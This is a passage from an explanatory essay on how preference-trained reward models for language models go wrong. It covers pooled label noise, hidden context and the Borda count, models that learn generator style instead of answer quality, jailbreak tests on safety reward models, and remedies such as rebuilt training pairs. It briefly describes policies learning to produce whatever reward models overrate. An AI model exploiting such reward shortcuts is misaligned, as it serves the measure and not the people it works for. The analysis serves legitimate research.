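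The second result comes from economists who model how people choose between products or ways to travel. In their models, the gap is μ(v₁ − v₂), where v is the value of an option to the person choosing and μ is a scale that is higher for people who choose more consistently. Economists can estimate only μ(v₁ − v₂) from the choices, not μ and the difference in value separately, so people with strong preferences who choose carelessly can look the same as people with mild preferences who choose carefully.

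This becomes a problem when researchers combine surveys about hypothetical choices with records of real ones, because the two kinds of data usually contain different amounts of noise. Swait and Louviere addressed it in 1993 by giving each source its own scale parameter. Researchers set one source's scale to 1 and estimate the others relative to it. *Combining sources of preference data* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999) introduced the idea of testing whether the same process generated the choices in both kinds of data. If multiplying one source's estimated values by a single number makes them match the other's, the sources share the same tastes and differ only in noise. Otherwise, their tastes differ and a scale parameter won't fix it. Separating taste from noise is harder when comparing individual people, and economists have disagreed about how much of the apparent variety in taste is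 really variety in noise.

The usual loss for reward models uses one scale for the whole pooled dataset. If careful labellers judged answers about recipes and hurried ones judged answers about travel, the recipe answers will get wider score gaps even if they don't differ more in quality than the travel answers do.

Differences in noise between sources can even reverse a ranking. Suppose everyone agrees that A is worth 2, B is worth 1.5 and C is worth 0. Hurried labellers with a scale of 0.5 compare A with C, careful labellers with a scale of 2 compare B with C, and nobody compares A with B. The first comparison produces a gap of 1 (0.5 × 2) and the second a gap of 3 (2 × 1.5), so the reward model puts B 2 points above A. Fitting a separate scale for each source would prevent this, provided the sources overlap enough to estimate the scales. Some newer reward modelling methods estimate the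 strength of each preference or condition on its source, which can have a similar effect.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) group these cases under the term hidden context, meaning any information that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, the instructions, the day of the week or a lapse of attention. They prove that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer from the set.

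The core of the proof is short. At the lowest loss, every answer a satisfies

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where the sums run over all the other answers c, and p(a, c) is the share of labels that prefer a to c. In other words, the average win rate that the model predicts for an answer equals its actual average win rate. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the order of the scores has to match the order of the actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally common pairs and a model that can give any answer any score. A small penalty on large scores, which the full proof includes, doesn't change the result.

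A win rate measures how many people prefer an answer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the few who need the grant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of users gain 10 points from an answer that mentions the grant and 80% lose 1 point. That answer is worth 1.2 points more on average than one that doesn't mention the grant. But 80% of the labels go against it, so the reward model scores it 1.39 lower than the other answer. Pooling has made the model prefer the answer that is worse on average, rather than only shrinking the gap.

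Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even if, in every pair, most labels favour the answer with the higher average value. For example, suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Suppose also that the majority cares so much about A that A has the highest average value.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
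|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The reward model predicts that A would beat B 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Without C in the data, it would rank this pair correctly, with a score gap of 0.41 in A's favour. So adding answers from a weak generator to a dataset can reverse the model's ranking of two answers that were already there. Most preference datasets have only one or a few pairs per prompt, so in practice the effect would have to come from similar answers to other prompts, and it may be weaker.

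The researchers checked their theory in a small simulation where each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their own number. The rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, each half of the time, depending on a hidden variable. Every option's average value was therefore its own number, but the learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an option of 0.9, worth 1.8 or nothing, level with an option that is always worth 0.4.

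They also give a condition under which the reward model ranks answers by their average value. The hidden context moves individual judgments of an answer above or below its average. The ranking holds if these deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution isn't too unusual. Random noise that affects all answers alike meets this condition, but it isn't met when people disagree about particular kinds of answer, such as long ones, cautious ones or ones that mention a grant.

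More data of the same kind won't help. The same researchers also proved that no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited labels. Recovering it would require other information, such as the strength of each preference.

Whether average value is the right target is a separate question. The Borda count is equivalent to averaging each answer's percentile in each person's own ranking. This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but might be welcome if the extreme minority wanted something dangerous. A known weakness of the rule is that voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, and labellers could do the same.

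### What happened when researchers added noise

The theory predicts that random flips will shrink score differences long before they scramble the order of the scores. The label-flipping experiment by Shen and colleagues tests this. For each starting model and dataset, the table shows the share of its best accuracy that the reward model kept when 30% of the labels were flipped.

| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
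|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat version, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Accuracy held up fairly well until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. Both this and the clustering of the predicted probabilities around 50% fit the flip formula. The larger models weren't more robust. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had the two lowest figures in the table, although its chat version, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, did much better on the same datasets.

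The probabilities moved more quickly towards 50% with HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena than with the other two datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have already contained more noise. That would make sense, because existing errors and added flips combine to lower the cap.

These models are small and old by 2026 standards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Instead of human labellers, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They generated answers to 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with one small language model and paired the answers into 300,000 comparisons. In the clean data, the answer with the higher true score always won. In the noisy data, they drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability for that pair, and 33.6% of the labels differed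 from the clean ones.

They then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the highest average true score it reached. With clean labels, this peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same curve fitted the results with noisy labels, though less closely. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, it explained 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones, compared with 98.9% and 96.3% for a model with 1.7 billion. The researchers suspect that noisy data need more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear. They also trained a model with 4 billion parameters, but only on clean labels.

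Those percentages describe the shape of the curve, not its height, so they don't show how much the noise reduced quality. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of labels, and flipped clear and close preferences equally often. The newer study changed a similar share, about a third, but changed the labels of close pairs more often. A pair with a true gap of 0.1 had a 48% chance of getting the wrong label, while a pair with a gap of 3 had a 5% chance. This noise doesn't flatten the scores relative to the truth, because labels are more mixed when the true gap is smaller, and the gap that best fits them is the true one. The clean labels, by contrast, contain no direct information about how far apart two answers are.

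Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with enough comparisons, labels with this kind of noise can support nearly as much improvement as clean ones. Their proof ranks answers by Borda count, the share of its comparisons that an answer wins. This works because everyone in their model has the same values and the errors are independent. Neither experiment had labellers who disagreed systematically, so neither shows what happens when labellers from different sources in a pooled dataset have different preferences.

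### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF provide a test with real disagreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on eleven mixtures of the two kinds of label. The mixtures ran from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, each with 42,000 comparisons. Besides the worse-than-chance results at the two extremes, Anthropic found that larger models lost less accuracy on each kind when trained on mixtures, and that their accuracy depended less on the exact proportions.

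This fits Anthropic's suspicion that the reward models classify each request before scoring the answers, which larger models may do better. A model that does this can infer the hidden context from the prompt.

Anthropic also mixed its data with comparisons of summaries, and accuracy didn't fall on either. It concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is fairly unusual. Adding a source on a different subject may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, as long as its labels don't contradict the others on similar prompts.

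Siththaranjan and colleagues studied prompts where the two standards conflict. They trained three reward models on HH-RLHF and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each model scored one safe answer and one harmful answer to each jailbreak.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
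| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Compared with training on helpfulness alone, pooling lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 4.4 points and halved the share of jailbreaks on which the model preferred the harmful answer. That's probably a good tradeoff for someone who needs one reward model for both purposes. But the pooled model still preferred the harmful answer far more often than the model trained on harmlessness alone. The researchers attribute this to the pooling, since a harmful answer to a jailbreak is usually the more "helpful" of the two. The model trained only on harmlessness scored at chance on helpfulness, whereas the one in Anthropic's experiment scored below chance, so the severity of the conflict seems to vary with the model or the version of the data.

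They also trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, and calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from differences between the answers. In one version, the share was 89% for helpfulness labels, 77% for harmlessness labels and 53% for both together. In a second version, the shares were 63%, 53% and 41%. The remainder is their estimate of the effect of hidden context, and it was largest for the pooled labels in both versions.

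HH-RLHF also shows signs of flattening. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) found that reward models trained on it produced gaps clustered near zero, although GPT-4's ratings of preference strength were widely spread. Averaging alone can't explain why Anthropic's model trained on both kinds of label was slightly underconfident, because a pooled gap should match the pooled labels exactly. One possible cause is a compromise between pairs that are inconsistent with each other, like the one that narrowed the gap between A and C from 3 to 2.36.

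### Are flatter scores just better calibrated?

One view is that smaller score differences don't need fixing. When people disagree about two answers, a small difference is accurate because a large one would imply a consensus that doesn't exist. The flipping experiment seems to support this view, because flipping 30% of UltraFeedback's labels more than halved the calibration error.

The lower calibration error isn't evidence that the flatter probabilities match real disagreement. Shen and colleagues measured it on pairs from RewardBench, which designates one winner per pair and doesn't record how many people would choose each answer. They also point out that a model that always predicts the average label would have zero error. The average label is 50% because they count every pair in both orders, so a reward model that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly calibrated on this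 test, even though it couldn't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

Overconfidence can also be corrected without wrong labels. Dividing all of the original model's scores by a suitable constant would have moved its probabilities towards 50% without changing the order of any two answers. With 30% of the labels flipped, this model, the chat version of Llama 2, lost about 6% of its best accuracy on UltraFeedback.

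The objection has more force when the disagreement is real. In the earlier example of two sources with gaps of 2 and −1, the pooled model predicts that 57.5% of labellers will prefer the first answer. This prediction is perfectly calibrated for the mixture, and no better one is possible if the assistant serves both groups equally and can't tell them apart. But it gives almost no information about either group. It would be right about only 57.5% of individual labels, while a model given the source would be right about 81%. Its average loss would be 0.68, compared with 0.47 for the model given the source and 0.69 for guessing.

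Random errors, unlike real disagreement, cause the reward model to learn the wrong probability. If 88% of people prefer an answer but 30% of the labels are reversed by mistake, the model will learn a probability of 65%. It would appear well calibrated on held-out labels with the same error rate, even though the correct probability is 88%. Having the same people repeat their judgments would help distinguish these errors from real disagreement.

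## How a reward model can learn to recognise the generator instead of the better answer

A pooled dataset can mislead a reward model even when every label in it is correct. Suppose the labellers at the household-advice company all agree about what makes a good answer, and the competitor's model usually writes better answers than the company's early model. The competitor's model also has a recognisable style, opening with a one-line summary and putting the steps in a bulleted list. A reward model that gives higher scores to answers in this style will predict most of the labels without judging the advice.

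Style is often easier for a reward model to learn than quality. The bulleted lists appear in thousands of rows about stains, recipes and leaking taps, usually in the chosen answer, so most of these rows teach the model to score lists higher. Learning that a cleaning method should first be tested on a hidden corner of the rug helps the model predict the chosen answer only in the few rows about stains.

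### A model that knows only the generator

In an extreme case, every pair has one answer from the competitor's model and one from the early model, and the competitor's answer wins 78% of the time. A reward model that can recognise only the generator will score every answer from the competitor's model 1.27 points above the early model's, because σ(1.27) is 0.78. Its average loss is 0.53, compared with 0.69 for guessing, and a calibration test on held-out rows would find no error.

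| Test pairs | Size of score gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from each generator | 1.27 | 78% |
| Of those, pairs where the early model's answer is better | 1.27, in the wrong direction | 0% |
| Both answers from the competitor's model | 0 | 50%, by guessing |
| Both answers from the early model | 0 | 50%, by guessing |

The within-policy spread is zero for both generators, so RLHF would learn nothing from comparing several answers by the same generator.

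With more than two generators, a reward model like this is effectively a league table with one score per generator. Chatbot Arena publishes such a table for language models. Its Elo ratings use the same logistic function on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a reward gap of 1.27 is about 220 Elo points.

Recognising the generator can help a reward model pick the better answer. If the competitor's model is better, its answer is the best guess for anyone who has to choose without reading either one. A real reward model probably combines this kind of guess with some judgment of the content. Guessing by generator fails when both answers come from the same generator, when a new generator has an unfamiliar style, or when a weak model has picked up a strong model's style.

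### When a pair stops teaching

A pair's pull on its score gap shrinks as the gap widens, whatever the reason for the gap.

| Gap in favour of the chosen answer | Probability given to the label | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1.27 | 78% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |

When the reward model already scores the chosen answer 4 points above the rejected one, it takes about 28 such pairs to change the model as much as one pair with a gap of 0. If a difference in style has already produced that gap, the model learns almost nothing more from the pair, however good the advice in the chosen answer is.

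How much learning this prevents depends on how reliably the generator predicts the label. In the 78% example, the gap settles at 1.27, and the 22 rows in every hundred that contradict the style each pull with a strength of 0.78. Those rows push the model strongly to learn what the early model sometimes does better. For style to produce a gap of 4, the generator has to predict about 98% of the labels. That can easily happen when developers label the stronger model's answer as better without having anyone judge the pairs. No row then contradicts the style, so the gap keeps growing and the pull fades.

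### Benchmarks that generator names can predict

The most direct evidence comes from video. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well the two generators' names predict human preferences in three public test sets. For each pair of videos, their predictor chose the generator that had beaten the other more often in a separate part of the same test set, without using the videos themselves. They compared it with nine reward models, including VideoReward, which learned from human preferences between videos.

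| Test set | Generators | Generator names alone | VideoReward | Best of the nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

The comparison favours the predictor, which learned from labels in the same test sets while the reward models didn't. It shows how much a reward model could gain from recognising generators, but it doesn't show that any of them does so. Still, it makes high scores on these test sets hard to interpret. On GenAI-Bench, the nine reward models finished in the same order as on a separate test of whether they prefer a large generator's video to a smaller one's for the same prompt.

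The researchers tested whether VideoReward had learned this shortcut by comparing how often each generator in VBench-2.0 won in human judgments with how often it won by VideoReward's scores.

| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | Win rate, people | Win rate, VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Yes | 64.6% | 70.9% |
| CogVideo | Yes | 28.1% | 40.9% |
| Sora | No | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| HunyuanVideo | No | 47.6% | 41.1% |

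VideoReward overrated both of the generators it had trained on and underrated both of the others. CogVideo is the strongest example. It had won 44.8% of its comparisons in VideoReward's training data. On the new test, it won only 28.1% of the comparisons judged by people, but VideoReward's scores gave it a win rate much closer to 44.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that VideoReward carried over the rankings from its training data. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They point out that with only four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight. The Kling version in the test also differs from the two in the training data.

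### Training pairs that share a generator

A reward model can't pick the winner by recognising the generator when both answers come from the same one. Li and colleagues built 160,000 training pairs by taking a generated video and making a worse version of it, and in most pairs both videos came from the same generator. Five of their eight kinds of change kept the generator, such as cutting the video into six segments and shuffling them, holding frames to make the motion stutter, or rendering the same prompt again with fewer processing steps. The other three replaced the generator with a weaker one. The original always counted as the winner, so no one had to label the pairs.

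The researchers trained one reward model on these pairs alone, starting from the same base model as VideoReward, and a second by continuing to train VideoReward.

| Test set | VideoReward | Altered pairs only | VideoReward, then altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBench-2.0 | 56.3% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9% | 67.9% | 68.2% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4% | 61.2% | 69.0% |

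VideoReward's figure for VBench-2.0 is higher here than in the earlier table because this test used more pairs. The altered pairs helped most on VBench-2.0, where half the generators were new to VideoReward. Leaving out the three kinds of pair with a weaker generator lowered the first model's accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.9 points on the other three test sets, so most of what it learned came from pairs that a model can't solve by recognising the generator.

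The improvement on VBench-2.0 doesn't prove that the shortcut has gone, though. After the extra training, VideoReward favoured the generators that people favour, but too strongly, giving Kling a win rate of 81.2% and CogVideo one of 9.7%. On average, its win rates were further from people's than before. Part of the improvement may come from separating good generators from bad ones more sharply, which three of the eight kinds of pair train it to do.

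The altered videos also showed that the reward models had learned little about frame order from human preferences. People spotted the shuffled video in all 45 pairs they judged, while VideoReward was right 60.8% of the time and six of the nine reward models did no better than chance. Giving the models more frames hardly helped on average. When two generators produce videos that look different in every frame, a model can predict many of the labels without using the order of the frames. Training on the altered pairs raised accuracy on shuffled videos with new prompts to at least 84.9%, although the training data included the same kind of shuffle.

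### Pairing a policy's answers with a stronger model's

In text, the shortcut may matter most when developers pair a strong model's answers with those of the policy they are training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More is Less* with six language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained them directly with DPO, without separate reward models. The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, but an answer's score is the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has become to write it, times a constant. The argument about shrinking pulls therefore applies to DPO too, but the results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

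Each dataset used the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The answers and the way of choosing the winner varied.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | How the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | The policy's own | A reward model picked the best and worst |
| GPT-4o's | The policy's own | Assumed GPT-4o's was better |
| A larger open model's | The policy's own | Assumed the larger model's was better |
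| The one people chose in the original dataset | The policy's own | Assumed the original was better |
| From a pool of six similar models | From the same pool | A reward model picked the best and worst |
| From a pool of eleven models, including GPT-4o | From the same pool | A reward model picked the best and worst |
| From the original dataset | From the original dataset | Human labels |

The researchers then tested how often each policy gave harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them, with GPT-4o as the judge. For all six models, the policy trained only on its own answers was the safest. Policies trained on the two pools came next, and those trained on their own answers paired with answers from GPT-4o, a larger model or the original dataset were the least safe.

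Two measurements suggest that the reward model learned to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of which answer was better. When GPT-4o's answers were the winners, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A loss of 0.018 corresponds to a gap of 4 between the two answers' rewards, so by then the model had little left to learn from those pairs. When both answers came from the policy, the loss fell slowly. The researchers also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of an answer, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the policy's almost perfectly, but its scores for the policy's own chosen and rejected answers overlapped considerably.

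Across all the datasets, policies were safest when the classifier could separate the chosen and rejected answers moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the classifier does very badly, the two answers may differ little in safety or the labels may be inconsistent.

It's unclear which features the policies picked up on. The researchers took the pairs in which the winner came from the original dataset and tested three changes separately. They matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, removed leftover speaker labels and list symbols, or kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these made the policy noticeably safer, so simple corrections for length and format may leave most of a shortcut in place.

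There are other possible explanations. In the three worst datasets, nobody checked whether the chosen answer was actually safer. If GPT-4o and the policy both refuse a harmful request, the policy learns from that pair to write more like GPT-4o but learns nothing about safety. Comparing the pools with the policy's own answers is fairer, because a reward model picked the winner in each case. That difference is smaller, and it depends on the measure. On a cruder measure based on keywords, the pool of eleven models did at least as well as the policy's own answers for all six models. A policy's own answers are also on-policy data, which could help for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

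When the researchers repeated the experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, they found no comparable harm from mixing generators on general tasks. Each model's average score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning varied by no more than about two percentage points across the datasets, though these tests may not be very sensitive to preference training.

### When stronger-over-weaker pairs work

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give evidence that such pairs can even be very useful. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, after it had learned to follow instructions but before preference training. For each prompt, the chosen answer came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Nobody judged the answers, so knowing the generator was enough to predict every label.

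DPO on these pairs raised the model's average score on 11 standard tests from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored only 57.5, so the policy wasn't just copying a better model.

When GPT-4o judged the same pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, so by its standards about a fifth of the labels were wrong. But using GPT-4o's labels instead made little difference, with an average score of 62.9. The policy evidently learned something useful even though knowing which model wrote each answer was enough to predict every label.

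The researchers also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, always treating the larger model's answer as the preferred one. Results improved as the average difference in quality between the answers grew, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Two pairings made the policy worse. They paired the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, with the 32-billion and 14-billion models. The researchers suspect that training discouraged good behaviour here, because even the rejected answers were much better than the policy's own.

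Their mathematical explanation uses a simple classifier, the student, that learns from two others. For each example, the student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's label to the weaker one's. Let α₀, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher match the truth, where 1 is a perfect match. In a setting with enough dimensions, training for a suitable time is very likely to improve the student if

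(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀s

where s is the overlap between the student's own errors and the difference between the two teachers' errors. The left side is the useful signal and the right side is the misleading one. With invented values of 0.8 for the student, 0.5 for the stronger teacher and 0.3 for the weaker one, the condition holds as long as s is below 0.09. The student can therefore learn from two teachers that are both worse than it is. Unrelated errors hardly overlap in a setting with many dimensions, so most pairs of teachers should help. Language models may be less well behaved, since they often learn from similar data and from each other's answers.

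Another of their experiments shows how the same process can go wrong. They paired answers that had three bold headings with answers that had two, and always chose the one with three. Training raised the model's average from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. When both answers had three headings, the average hardly changed. Preference training extends whatever difference the pairs contain well beyond the examples, and it does so as readily for style as for quality.

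The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that policies can do well on general tests after training on pairs from different generators, and the harm that Wang and colleagues found was to safety. The difference in generators may also matter. Two Qwen models probably write in a similar style, so much of the difference between their answers is in quality, while GPT-4o and a lightly trained policy also differ in many other ways.

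If this explanation is right, the important factor is how much of the difference between two generators is in the quality that developers want. Researchers could test this by training one reward model on pairs from sibling generators and another on pairs from unrelated generators, with equal differences in quality. Both models would then rank answers from a single unfamiliar generator, including answers to harmful requests. Neither study ran this test.

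### Reward models that overrate certain policies

Text reward models seem to favour particular language models. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used five reward models to score many language models' answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a standard test. It then compared each language model's average score with its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena. The two generally rose together, but some models scored far higher than their ratings justified. The clearest case was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 with additional preference training. Its average score sometimes beat those of models that users rated much higher.

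The correction is simple. For two language models, the Elo ratings give an expected win rate. Zhu and colleagues find the single number Δ which, when added to all of the overrated model's scores, makes the average win rate predicted by the reward model match the expected one:

average of σ(s_O + Δ − s_R) = expected win rate

Here s_O and s_R are the scores of the overrated model's answer and the reference model's answer to the same prompt. As an invented example, suppose the overrated model's Elo rating is 100 points below the reference model's, so it should win 36% of the time, but the reward model's scores imply 80%. If s_O − s_R is the same for every prompt, it has to change from 1.39 to −0.58, so Δ is −1.96. The researchers then use the corrected scores to pick the winner of each pair and train the reward model further on those pairs.

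They did this with 20,000 prompts and two models, GPT-4o mini and the overrated Gemma. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and spot subtle errors, a Skywork reward model's accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.9% on chat and from 69.9% to 71.5% overall. Further training on uncorrected labels had almost no effect, so the gain came from the correction. Three other reward models improved by 0.5 to 1.1 points overall. The fifth, which had overrated Gemma the least, got slightly worse.

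The corrected labels also show which features the Skywork model had favoured. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in chosen answers as in rejected ones, and bold text 1.24 times as often. Afterwards the ratios were 0.61 and 0.87. A ratio of 1 would be neutral, so the correction overshot for emojis. The length ratio barely changed, from 1.05 to 1.06.

Using one number per language model shifts the scores of all that model's answers equally, so it doesn't directly identify which answers are overrated. The amount of overrating also varied by subject, and fitting a separate correction for each of six kinds of prompt raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by another 0.9 points. More fundamentally, the method treats Arena votes as the truth, although Arena users may themselves be biased towards emojis and bold text.

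The cause of the overrating is unclear. Many of the overrated models had gone through preference training, and Zhu and colleagues suspect shared training methods or datasets. The reward models may have learned to recognise a style from their training pairs, as in the household-advice example. Alternatively, the overrated models may have trained on the preferences of similar reward models and learned to produce whatever such models overrate. Records of how both kinds of model were trained, and on what data, would help to distinguish these explanations.

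### Rebuilding pairs to break shortcuts

An early remedy, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), changes the training pairs so that style stops predicting the winner. It used a pool of 700,000 preference pairs from eight sources, including HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. The chosen answer was longer in about 60% of them.

Each prompt also received the chosen and rejected answers from two other random rows. A question about red wine on a rug might then have its own two answers, two about pancakes and two about a leaking tap. These six answers form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. In the eight pairs with one answer about the wine and one about something else, the answer about the wine is labelled the winner. The six pairs where neither answer is about the wine are labelled ties.

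The competitor's bulleted answer about pancakes now loses to the early model's plain answer about wine and ties with a plain answer about the tap. A reward model has to use the prompt to predict these labels, because neither length nor the generator's style can predict them. Many of the new pairs are very easy, so the researchers kept only those where a first reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. That left 2.4 million pairs in total.

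| RewardBench category | Original pairs | Rebuilt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The researchers also created a shortcut by adding the same opening phrase to 10% of the chosen answers. They later used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, some of which began with the phrase. The phrase misled the model trained on rebuilt pairs less often.

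Their reward model read both answers together, so the results may differ for the usual kind, which scores each answer separately. The method also treats anything that makes an answer better regardless of the prompt as a distraction, even clear writing and sound arithmetic, as well as emojis. This may contribute to the lower accuracy on reasoning, although Liu and colleagues suggest only that mathematics and code are less affected by such shortcuts to begin with.

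A later method targets specific features instead. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in four reward models trained on the Skywork collection, which pools several datasets. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

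To measure what the models had learned from such imbalances, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists. People like lists too, so a strong preference for a feature isn't necessarily an error.

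The remedy adds training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature loses. After further training on these pairs, the average rate at which models disagreed with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and overall performance on RewardBench held up. Unlike the method of Liu and colleagues, this remedy requires developers to name each feature in advance, and a generator's style may include many features that nobody has thought to name. Another option is to keep the original pairs and give less weight to those that a shortcut can explain.

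## What happens when the policy in training differs from the generators in the data

Rebuilding or reweighting pairs changes what a reward model learns from a dataset, but the dataset's answers stay the same while the policy keeps changing. Suppose the household-advice company starts RLHF with a new policy. Asked about red wine on a wool rug, the policy writes four answers. They share a format, all recommend blotting and cold water, and differ only in details such as whether to test the method on a hidden corner first.

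In the merged file, many losing answers recommended hot water, and the reward model learned to penalise that. None of the new answers mentions hot water, so that penalty doesn't help to rank them. The reward model scores them 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9, although a labeller would see clear differences. A reward model that mostly recognises generators has the same problem, because all four answers come from one generator.

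A second problem is that later in training the policy may write answers unlike any in the preference data, such as 600-word replies full of safety warnings, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Zhao uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference in the reward model's prediction quality between its training data and the optimised policy's answers, and points out that stronger optimisation takes the policy further from the answers that people labelled. The prompts can also change, so *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats prompt shift and policy shift as separate components.

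Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on the same prompts. Of the two described earlier, one used only the policy's answers and the other used only off-policy answers. The remaining three used mixtures of both. The off-policy answers came from UltraFeedback.

| Training pairs written by the policy | Variance of scores for the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
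|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The reward model trained on none of the policy's answers separated those answers least. Replacing half of its training pairs with pairs of the policy's answers raised its accuracy on the policy's answers by 5.3 points and lowered its accuracy on UltraFeedback by only 0.4 points. So a reward model trained on the mixed data did nearly as well on each kind of answer as one trained only on that kind.

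All five learned models exaggerated how far apart the answers were. The reward model that supplied the labels, which served as the truth in this experiment, had a variance of only 0.256 on the same scale.

### The score scale and the distance penalty

RLHF's penalty for drifting depends on the distance from a reference policy, normally the policy as it was before RLHF. Training maximises the average score minus this penalty:

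J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

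This objective has an exact solution, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, use as the starting point for comparing training methods:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

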